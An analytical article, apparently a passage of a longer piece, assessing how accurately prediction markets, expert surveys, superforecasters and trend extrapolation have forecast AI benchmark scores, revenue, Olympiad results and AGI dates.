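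Polymarket reused the rule for 2026. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows YES trading at 82 cents in June, on only $6,000 of volume. The next month, several models scored a perfect 42. An unofficial copy of Polymarket's page, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, shows NO at 78.5% after that. YES had fallen by about 60 points even though AI had done better than ever, probably because traders had read the rule. Anyone who treated the new price as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have concluded the opposite of what was true.

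Three finished questions have a surviving price from before the outcome: the browser at 48.5%, GPT-5.5 at 95% and Olympiad gold on Manifold at 45%. Counting all three as having happened, the squared errors are 0.265, 0.003 and 0.303, and the Brier score is 0.19. Using Manifold's earlier price of 82% instead of 45% lowers the score to 0.10. Three questions are far too few for the score to mean much, and the prices were recorded at different lengths of time before the outcomes and on two kinds of platform. Because all three events happened, answering 100% to every question would have given a perfect score.

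### What 421 people expected of 2025

Forecasts made with no money at stake are easier to check. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people about the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares these predictions with the results. Most respondents worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

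| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
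| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with some too high and others too low. Some of the accuracy on FrontierMath may be due to timing, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 24% around the time people were answering. The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

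The survey also asked whether OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models would rise by the end of the year. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Epoch AI found that many respondents had doubted models could give amateurs much help with biological weapons.

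One of these questions also ran on Manifold, as *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, with the possible scores divided into six bands. Traders put 59% on a score of 50% or more and only 12% on the band from 40% to 45%, which contained the result. Equal probabilities for all six bands would have put 17% on the correct one. The survey did much better, but the Manifold market had only 14 traders, and its prices are undated.

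Epoch AI also checked whether people who expected human-level AI soon were better forecasters. They predicted faster progress on benchmarks, but were about as accurate as everyone else. How well someone predicts next year's benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence about whether to trust their AGI date.

### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

The Olympiad forecasts by superforecasters and experts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 participants. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Language models did far better than participants had expected on three tests: MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Superforecasters gave an average probability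 of 9.7% to the actual results on those tests and the Olympiad, and experts gave 24.6%.

The participants underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about two other technologies. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air also fell far short of their forecasts.

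Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Combining forecasts improved accuracy a lot, and the median forecast may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

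Trend lines have done fairly well on AI since then. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could do reliably grew at 1.04 times the pace in the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph it first published, which contained a mistake. Whether progress was ahead of schedule therefore depends on which of the group's two trend lines is used, even though both were fitted to much the same data.

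None of these comparisons includes a real-money market. The nearest evidence comes from ForecastBench, which tests AI systems and people on the same forecasting questions. Many of the questions come from prediction markets, and for those the forecasters are given the current price. By August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters, mostly on subjects other than AI. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) finds that 442 of them scored worse on market questions than the price they had been given. None reliably beat the price, though two came close, one of them the superforecasters' median. This suggests that a panel adds little when a well-traded market already exists, but many AI contracts are not well traded.

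The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is made up of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave it 81% and another quarter only 30%.

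One of the seven is the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's Claude models, the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies it as correct. Alpöge guided the early work, so the panel's question may not count this as a solution by AI. If it does, the solution came 14 years before the deadline, and the squared error is 0.04 for a forecast of 81% and 0.49 for one of 30%. The gap between the two groups shows that people who follow the field closely disagreed widely.

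### Which way do the errors lean?

Most of the evidence suggests that forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, at least until 2024. This evidence includes the 2022 tournament, the early Olympiad forecasts, and an Open Philanthropy study of a Metaculus tournament on AI with cash prizes. Participants in the Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated indirect measures of progress, such as computing power and the number of publications. According to the study, nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

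The 2025 survey shows no such bias on benchmarks, perhaps because forecasters had learned from earlier misses, or because the respondents, who volunteered through a newsletter and social media, were more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone else. They still underestimated revenue by half and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

The forecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 had no contracts and nothing to hedge, so their error must have been in their beliefs. The same goes for Manifold's traders in July 2025. Hedging by people who expect to grow rich from AI could in principle also make prices on AI milestones too low. A price on a capability contract could easily reflect both the same mistaken beliefs and a hedging premium, and outcomes alone can't separate the two.

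One would expect the opposite error on announcements. Customers overpay for YES, long shots tend to be overpriced, and the long wait for payment discourages people from betting against a distant deadline, all of which should make contracts on AGI announcements too expensive. The 2025 contract on OpenAI announcing AGI ended with YES near zero, which fits this expectation, but that result would also have been likely if the contract had been fairly priced. Two contracts on product launches did resolve YES, the browser contract priced at 48.5 cents and the one on the release of GPT-5.5, but leaks of OpenAI's plans could have made both prices more accurate. The claim that markets expect announcements too early is plausible and largely untested.

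In the AI markets that have resolved, traders' information and the settlement rules mattered far more than any risk premium. Hedging, interest and the favourite-longshot bias usually shift a price by a few percentage points, or perhaps ten on a long-dated contract. By comparison, Manifold's Olympiad price moved by 37 points before the contest, and buyers of Polymarket's contract lost their whole stake because of the settlement rule.

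### Forecasts of AGI

A question such as which company will lead the Arena on 31 October has a date, a source and an answer within weeks, while forecasts of AGI have none of these. Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, *Mantic Monday*, lists the questions its author would most like markets to answer, including whether the AI bubble will pop and whether larger models will lead all the way to AGI. Markets on these questions are missing because some look too far ahead, some depend on a condition and some are hard to settle.

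Sarma and colleagues, in their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting for RAND, make the basic problem plain. The field has no finished forecasts of AGI to score, so nobody can say whether a 2033 date is well calibrated. Good results on short questions, including Metaculus's, do not carry over automatically. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

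The review documents how the forecasts have moved. The median date for AGI on Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which estimates when computing power will match that of the brain, gave a date of about 2050, or around 2030 with newer data. As time passes without AGI, a median date should move later. The Metaculus median instead moved 37 years earlier, so either the 2020 forecast was far too late or today's is too early.

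Some earlier research found that people tend to predict AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. Metaculus's current date is only seven years away, so its users at least no longer follow that pattern. But the different methods are not independent checks, because forecasters, survey respondents and model builders all saw the same new AI systems. Markets often move to earlier dates after a major release.

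Sarma and colleagues argue that markets and surveys differ partly because they define AGI differently. A platform can't settle a question on "AGI" itself, so it has to choose a narrower target that people can verify. That target is easier to reach, which would make market dates earlier than those from surveys with a broader definition. They also point to money tied up for decades, traders drawn from technology circles, and wealthy people with a stake in AI who might move prices in a thin market.

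The argument about definitions is convincing for Metaculus, where a system only has to pass a list of tests rather than do every job. It does not hold for every contract. Polymarket's Olympiad contract was much harder to win than "an AI wins gold" because it added a condition about two websites. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI could pay out without AGI existing, or fail to pay out even if AGI exists, so its price can be above or below the chance that AGI exists by the deadline.

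The next big test of long-range forecasts comes in 2030, when more questions from the 2022 tournament resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Accuracy on the 38 short-range questions doesn't yet help us choose between the two groups, because it had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about risks over the rest of the century.
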